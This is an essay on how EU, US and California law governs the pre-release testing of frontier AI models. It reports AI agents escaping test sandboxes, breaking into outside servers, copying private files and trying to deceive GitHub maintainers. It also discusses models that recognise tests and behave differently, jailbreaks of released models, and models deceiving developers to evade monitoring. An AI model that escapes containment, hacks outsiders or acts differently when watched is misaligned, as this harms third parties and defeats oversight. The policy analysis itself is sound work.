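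### The objection that contained tests are unrealistic

Containment can make a test less informative. A simulated internet has fewer people and websites than the real one, and its automated characters may respond strangely. An agent may notice this and conclude that it is being tested. In a paper of 13 November, the developer Anthropic raised a similar concern, arguing that tests using a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

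Recognition can distort a result in either direction. Let *q* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, *r* its rate of harmful behaviour when it doesn't, and *s* the rate when it does. The tester then observes a rate of

(1 − *q*)*r* + *qs*

Suppose a model does harm in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and it recognises the test in 80% of runs. If it always behaves well when it recognises the test, the tester sees harm in only 2% of runs and underestimates the danger. If it thinks nobody can get hurt and does harm in 30% of the runs it recognises as tests, the tester sees harm in 26% of runs and overestimates the danger. Without knowing how often the model recognises the test and how often it does harm in those runs, the tester can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

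A tester can arguably make what the agent encounters in a simulation more realistic without making it easier for anything to get out. This takes money and time, and some things remain hard to imitate. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy.

A live internet connection also doesn't guarantee that a model will believe a test is real. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 was on the real internet but concluded that the internet was simulated. The connection exposed strangers to harm without giving Anthropic a clean measure of how the model acts when it believes the stakes are real.

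The objection is weaker for tests of skill. An agent that breaks into a well-built practice network has shown that it can do so, even if it knew the network was artificial. A failure to break in is much weaker evidence that it can't. The objection applies much more strongly to tests of how a model tends to behave, because their results depend on what the model believes about its situation.

Developers can reduce the problem by using material from past events. Business Standard also reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents. A recording preserves details that a designer might not think to invent, and replaying it in isolation puts no new victims at risk. But a recording can't show how an agent would respond to a situation that has never occurred, so every offline test leaves some uncertainty. A developer might reasonably accept that uncertainty when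 the alternative is to turn off an agent's safeguards and let it interact with people who haven't agreed to take part.

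## The EU AI Act's exclusion for testing before release

The American and Australian guidance on testing is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for severe risks, yet it also excludes research and testing done before a model or product reaches the market. Developers therefore have a duty to test, but it is much less clear that the Act regulates how they do it. The European Commission, which supervises these developers through its AI Office, has disagreed with several lawyers and legislators about the Act's scope since the summer's incidents.

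### Two exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's model for studying proteins would probably qualify as long as that was its only purpose. A company's research model is a harder case because the company may also use it to improve its products.

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, confirms that the exclusion covers commercial, product-oriented testing, although the developer must comply with the Act if that work leads to a product on the market. Other EU law, such as the rules on personal data, still applies during the test.

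Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, in the course of business, for distribution or use, whether or not customers pay. Selling access over the internet normally counts, but letting a few employees in California use a model does not. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use in the EU, either by a customer or by the developer itself. The Act applies the term "putting into service" only to AI systems, such as an agent with its tools and software. A general-purpose model comes within the Act when its developer places it on the market.

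The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Developers can therefore also argue that an unreleased model does not yet meet the definition, so the duties on general-purpose models do not apply to it.

### When a test leaves the laboratory

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the phrase, which would include an agent attacking a stranger's server during a test.

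OpenAI's July test fits that definition badly. The company meant the agents to stay in their sandboxes, and it was measuring hacking skill, not whether a product complied with the Act. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the provision applied to such an escape. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an escape is an accident during a simulated test and does not make the test a real-world one. That argument would be weaker for an evaluator who deliberately gave agents live internet access, as AISI did in Britain.

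The Act does regulate real-world testing of some high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Recital 141 describes the regime, and Article 60 sets the conditions. Under the 2024 text, a company that wants to test a recruitment system on real applicants must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority, obtain approval and register the test. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either fix the problem at once or suspend the test.

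The duty to suspend is a legal version of the stop rule that OpenAI lacked in July. But Article 60 applies to listed high-risk uses, and testing a general-purpose model's hacking ability is not normally one of them. So if a developer lost the exclusion because its test had reached the real world, Article 60 would not automatically apply, and the Commission would have to find another duty in the Act that covered the test.

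The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act from 27 July 2026, postponed some requirements but not the duties on general-purpose models. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main requirements for listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028. The postponed requirements are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 60 is in Chapter VI. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the models' developers since 2 August 2026.

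### Duties that reach back before release

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes a model is this capable if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats.

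Some evaluation has to happen before release, because a test of whether a model is safe to release is of little use afterward. Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. Recital 114 calls for evaluation particularly before the first release. Under Recital 115, developers should report a serious incident even if the model's development caused it.

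Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. The Commission repeated this view to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, saying that the duties apply from the start of that run until the model is retired. Under the guidelines, the life cycle also includes the same developer's later work on the model, even after release.

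The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the EU, is more demanding. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, quotes the chapter's measures on assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life. Companies that sign the Code promise to continue developing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If a company applied that promise to every high-risk test, the promise would be almost a rule on testing itself.

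| Source | What it covers before release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Evaluation, risks from development, incident reports and cybersecurity | Binding on developers within the Act's scope |
| Recitals 114 and 115 | Evaluation before first release; incidents during development | Help courts interpret the articles but create no separate duties |
| Commission guidelines | The model's life from the large pre-training run onward | The Commission's reading, which a court can reject |
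| Code of Practice | Risk assessment, and a decision on whether to continue development | Voluntary, and a way for signatories to show compliance |

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the Code's signatories. Meta did not sign. Signing does not make the Code law or exempt a company from the law, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. But a signatory that ignores one of the Code's measures will find it harder to show that it complied with Article 55. A company that did not sign has to show compliance another way.

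The Act's binding requirements on outside testing can be confused with the expectations in the voluntary Code. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. Article 55 requires an evaluation but does not specify who must carry it out. The Code sets more detailed expectations, including that outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not explain what this means in practice. They suggest that limited access might be enough for a minor update, while a large increase in capabilities might require access to the model's internal workings.

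Lawyers can reconcile Article 55 with the exclusion in Article 2(8) in at least two ways. On the narrower reading, the Article 55 duties become enforceable when the developer releases the model, and the developer must then show that it did the necessary work beforehand. If it cancels the release, it never owed those duties. On the Commission's reading, a developer already owes them during training and testing. If a model harmed an outsider in June and its developer planned to release it in September, the narrower reading would mean that the developer had no duty under the Act to report the harm in June. That fits poorly with a requirement to report "without undue delay". But the narrower reading gives the exclusion a clear meaning, whereas on the Commission's reading it would exclude little for the most capable models.

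### Two models in the same test

OpenAI's July test is a useful example because its agents ran on both a model OpenAI sold, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an internal research model it never planned to release.

Article 2(8) excludes testing only before a model is placed on the market, so OpenAI could no longer rely on it if Sol was on the EU market by the time of the test. The test version had fewer safeguards than the one customers use, but this probably makes no difference. Switching off a filter around a model does not create a new model, and the guidelines count further work by the same developer as part of the original model's life. If Sol also met the threshold for systemic risk, it is fairly clear that OpenAI had to assess and reduce its systemic risks, including the risk of losing control of it, during the test as well as during customer use.

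Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The theft of private data from Hugging Face could qualify, depending partly on whose data it was. A failed attempt to get online probably wouldn't qualify, so many of the near-misses covered by the American guidance could go unreported. The Code goes further than the Act's definition by specifically including serious cybersecurity breaches.

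The date of the intrusion raises a separate problem, because OpenAI already had these duties in July but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August. OpenAI could reasonably object to a fine for conduct that ended before then. Its objection would be weaker if the breach continued after that, for example because it still had not reported a serious incident.

The Act's wording supports OpenAI's position on the research model, because OpenAI had not placed the model on the market and it was arguably still in development. Under Recital 97, the duties on models also should not apply to purely internal use that is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A lawyer for the Commission might answer that the agents did affect people's rights when they copied a user's private files. That is a reasonable reading of the recital,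 but a recital cannot by itself extend the Act to a model that the articles leave out.

Pistillo examines another way the Act might apply to a developer. A model used inside the company may form part of an AI system that the developer has put into service "for own use in the Union", which could bring the developer within the Act even if it sells nothing. The same could be true if staff in the EU used the output of a foreign system. On this view, Article 2(8) exempts testing before internal deployment but not a model already in use inside the company. Pistillo calls the issue an open question.

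This argument would help the Commission more with a company that used its unreleased models at a European office than with the July test, because only a few employees used the research model and OpenAI was still testing it. The argument is also incomplete, because Article 55 applies to models, and showing that an agent is an AI system in service does not show that the model inside it has reached the market.

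In practice, Sol's presence may give the Commission a way to investigate both models. The agents worked together, so OpenAI could hardly explain what Sol did without describing the research model. An incident involving only an unreleased model would test the law better. Anthropic had one when an internal research model that was not intended for release broke into a company's application. If the narrower reading is right, a developer could avoid the Act by running its most dangerous tests only on models it never sells. That would be a perverse result, but judges may leave it to the legislature to correct.

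### The Commission's two answers

The Commission has given two justifications for its authority over escaped models, and they are not easy to reconcile. In September it based this authority on the model's whole life cycle. In October a Commission official gave a narrower explanation. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

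The spokesman Thomas Regnier's position was closer to the official's. He said the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" when a loss of control affects the internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argued that current rules do not cover the testing phase and leave Europeans unprotected.

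The official's version is attractive because it leaves ordinary research alone and lets the Commission act when somebody gets hurt, but the Act's text gives it little support. An agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anybody in the course of business, so an escape does not seem to count as placing a model on the market. And if the Act applies only once an agent escapes, it cannot require the developer to contain the test beforehand. The whole-life version would support a duty of containment, but the Commission would then have to explain what Article 2(8) still excludes.

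Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He attributes this to the Act's origins as product legislation, which centres on placing products on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, unless the legislature changes the Act first.

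### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A separate regulation on how the Commission conducts evaluations and fine proceedings took effect on 10 August. That regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also covers the technical means by which developers must give access to their models.

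These powers are easier to use against a product than against an unreleased model. OpenAI would lose customers if it had to withdraw Sol from the EU market, but a developer can't withdraw a model it never released there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also warned that a developer can say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which precautions they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until the developer has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would regulate the test itself, if the Commission has the authority to impose them.

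The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety, and about 20 were asked about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on conducting outside evaluations, including the need for enough time and expertise.

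OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had briefed the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported, and had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged those documents insufficient, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A request for information is a preliminary step and does not mean a company has broken the law.

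On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

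In ECO's article *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The article also reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages. The Commission evidently thinks that the duty to report can cover incidents during testing, even though one of its officials said it would not apply the rules at that stage.

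*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still gathering information by late November. In an open letter to the European Council, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure that the Act is fully enforced, with evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend heavily on developers' own declarations. Building that capacity may take time, since the AI Office has around 125 staff and American export controls made the EU wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos.

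## United States rules on testing before release

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 the federal government invited developers to voluntarily let it examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later it used export controls to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released. Some states have binding laws on frontier models, but those in California and New York mainly cover what developers publish and report.

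### The executive order and its 30-day window

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order instructs federal agencies and doesn't by itself put duties on private companies. Section 3 of the order gave the agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

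The first task was to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The second task was to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

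The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, which may happen well before the public can use the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered only two days of access would still satisfy the wording. A full 30 days would be about as long as the 20 business days that are appropriate for most models under the EU's code.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. But this limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on such powers against Anthropic.

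The order therefore does not require testing or set rules for how tests are run. It does set requirements for government access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements protect the developer's model and secrets, but they would do little to protect another company if an agent entered its server during a government test.

Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not include other frontier companies or provide for making the results public. The order opened early access to more developers and gave the NSA the central role. But its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make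 a biological weapon would not qualify.

### The confidential framework

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August and had begun talks on the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Many of the framework's details remained confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). It may include rules on how agencies isolate the models they test, but outsiders can't rely on such rules without being able to read them.

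Some secrecy is reasonable, because a good hacking benchmark may contain working attacks, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to look weaker or stronger than it is. It is harder to see why the government can't describe the threshold in general terms. Without a public definition, nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of a definition, and also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

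The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The extra step would take time, which matters because the window is at most 30 days, but it would let someone else check the NSA's work without publishing the benchmark. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since none exist.

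The Congressional Research Service identified different weaknesses. Developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers, which is the same access risk that other outside evaluation creates.

### A small testing centre with no permanent director

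The government's specialist AI testers work in a small centre within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of the September order on the term "super intelligence", which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14434.

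The centre's job is broader than the benchmark in the June order. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, including biological and chemical ones. It tests private developers' models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse. The page highlights one assessment, of GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai released that model in June with downloadable weights, so the centre could have tested it without asking permission.

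CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

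The halt in publication may matter more than the vacancy. A developer can learn from an unpublished test, but other evaluators can't check the method, and people who use the model can't compare the result with the developer's claims. The halt also makes it harder to judge whether the centre is independent of the White House, which is now in question.

On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the heads of science policy and cybersecurity. The stated reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings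 that the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and unless the centre publishes its results, outsiders would have trouble knowing whether they had.

Congress has never formally authorised the centre, which makes it easier for an administration to rename it or change its job. A bipartisan draft bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, for three years. Even then, the centre's existence would not require any developer to test a model, and developers that ran their own tests would not have to follow its voluntary guidelines.

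### The directive that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

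The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had raised the concern, and that researchers had found a way to get unrestricted access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed the severity, saying that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

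In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, though Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely to exist. The dispute was therefore about how much weakness is acceptable in a released model's safeguards, and a duty to test can't settle that unless the law also defines what counts as passing.

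The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June a second letter removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. A letter of 30 June ended the controls on both, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the department kept the right to re-evaluate its decision.

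### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. For this letter, Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

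The second ground fits the letter poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation covers a defined set of countries, while the letter restricted people from every country, a Canadian accountant as much as a Russian intelligence officer. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic problem with both grounds is that they require an export. When a person in Toronto sends Fable a prompt, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only an answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have it.

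Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the technology or source code has to be released to the person, and someone who types questions into Fable never sees its weights, architecture or code. The argument for control is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

Commerce's best reply may be that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why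 the possibility of distillation should make every chat with a model a release. The analogy seems right for ordinary users but weaker for someone who is systematically copying the model. A narrower order aimed at such people would have been easier to defend.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the matter. Members of Congress had also questioned the department's authority in a letter of 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

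The directive restricted who could use the models, including evaluators, but it did not require testing or regulate how tests were run. AISI's test of Mythos 5 in late July would apparently have needed an American licence if the controls had still been in force. Such a licence would have guarded against foreign access to the model, but it would not have protected the GitHub maintainers whom the model tried to deceive.

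### Requests and promises without legal force

On the same day as the second letter to Anthropic, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Lau and colleagues identify the company as OpenAI and the models as the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market within hours, and that probably played some part in OpenAI's decision.

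The word "voluntary" is therefore a little misleading. The June order creates no licensing power, but an administration that can send a letter like the one of 12 June has a way to penalize developers that refuse. Developers also have less protection than under a real licensing law, because there is no published standard to meet and no deadline for officials to answer.

On 29 September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to a September report from the Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but the Associated Press later noted that by November the administration had not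 said how it would monitor the companies.

The accord is voluntary, so it too neither requires companies to test nor regulates how they do it. Its external auditors could still be useful if they examined how a company contains its tests. An auditor who had asked OpenAI in June why some of its monitors were off during cyber tests might have prevented a good deal of trouble. But the accord doesn't oblige a company to hire an auditor who would ask this, or to act on the answer.

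### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, want to replace the invitation with a requirement. Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September, and the two introduced it in the House on 10 November. The bill is still before two House committees.

Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before first releasing such a model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review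 would be broader than the June order's cyber benchmark.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one optional 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government did not finish the review in that time, at most 60 days, the developer could deploy the model without any official finding about its dangers.

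This default protects developers from an agency that blocks a model by doing nothing. But an overworked agency would approve models by accident, most likely when several companies release powerful models at once. Whether the default is sensible depends on how many people the NSA assigns to the work. A legislature could keep the deadline and reduce the danger by limiting an unreviewed model to a small group of customers at first.

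The bill would require testing, since a covered model could not normally be released until the NSA had examined it. As reported, it sets no rules for the test itself. The NSA would receive information about a developer's safety tests only as part of its review of the finished model. The requirement would probably never have applied to OpenAI's internal research model, which was not meant for release. The NSA might have established how well GPT-5.6 Sol could hack before it was released, but it would not have learned from this that OpenAI was about to run hundreds of agents beside a package service they could break into.

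The NSA's tests would also need containment, as AISI's did in July. A law that sends every covered model to one agency would concentrate the testing of dangerous capabilities there, so the regulations would be an obvious place for rules on isolation and monitoring.

### The arguments over mandatory review

On the day Trump signed the June order, the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, called it a step in the right direction whose "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". Gottheimer's main argument was that, although Anthropic had cooperated with the government over an earlier Mythos model, officials could not count on every developer to do the same. This is the strongest point on his side, because a voluntary scheme works best on the companies that least need it, and a company with an alarming test result has the most to lose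 by sharing it.

He also argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is probably true for weapons tests, where the tester may need classified knowledge to judge whether an answer is useful. The argument is less convincing for cyber tests, which private evaluators already run to a high standard, though they still depend on developers for access.

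The first argument for voluntary review is speed. The June order's stated reason is that overly burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation. A delay of up to 60 days matters when companies release new models every few months, and it also keeps a better defensive tool from people who would use it to repair software. Voluntary arrangements are also quicker to set up. The agencies completed the June framework in about two months, while the bill would still need regulations after Congress passed it.

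Another argument against mandatory review is that the government may not be able to do it well. Its civilian testers have $10 million a year and no permanent director, and if they miss a dangerous ability, official approval gives false reassurance. This is a serious objection to passing the bill without funding, but not much of an objection to mandatory review itself, because Congress can pay for more testers.

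Some developers want a mandatory system. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Large developers have some self-interest in this, since they can absorb the cost of a review more easily than small ones. But the Fable episode gave developers another reason to prefer a statute, because under the bill Anthropic would have known before launch which agency was reviewing the model and when the review had to finish.

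On balance, the events of June weaken the case for the voluntary system more than the case for mandatory review. A voluntary system is attractive mainly because it leaves developers free to release their models, and it did not do that for Anthropic. Neither side says much about the safety of the tests, though mandatory review would probably lead to more tests, both at the NSA and at companies preparing for it.

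### State laws and a break-in that injures nobody

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, so it already applied when agents from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests entered other organisations' systems. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

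Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 is clearer than the EU's Act on this point because it covers internal use directly, which avoids disputes about when a model reaches the market.

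SB 53 indirectly requires developers to test their models, because a developer can hardly describe and follow a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities without assessing them. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or ways of containing them, but it can make a developer's own testing rules binding. If a developer's framework promises that cyber tests run offline, for example, running one with an internet connection would break the law. This gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises, which are harder to break.

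The law's incident reports are a separate matter. Suppose that an agent in an internal cyber test gets onto the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies private data. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $5 million. SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Access to the weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The break-in doesn't qualify, because the agent attacked a server and nobody was hurt.
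- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk has actually caused harm. The law defines such a risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model is one of the listed causes, but $5 million is only 0.5% of the financial threshold.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. The first half arguably describes the break-in very well, but the second half rules it out.
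- **Deception of the developer.** A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

Only the last of these could apply. If the agent disguised its traffic to evade the developer's monitors, the developer might have to report the incident. It could not easily rely on the exclusion, because the test was designed to bring out hacking of a practice target, not deception of the developer's own monitors. An agent that only used an open connection, however, would not have deceived anyone. Anthropic found no sign that its models had hidden what they did, so its incidents would probably not qualify. OpenAI's are harder to classify, since exploiting a flaw in a package service is not obviously deception.

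When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting threshold is much higher than in the voluntary American guidance of October, under which the same break-in would be a control incident. California may therefore receive no reports of the failures that precede a catastrophe.

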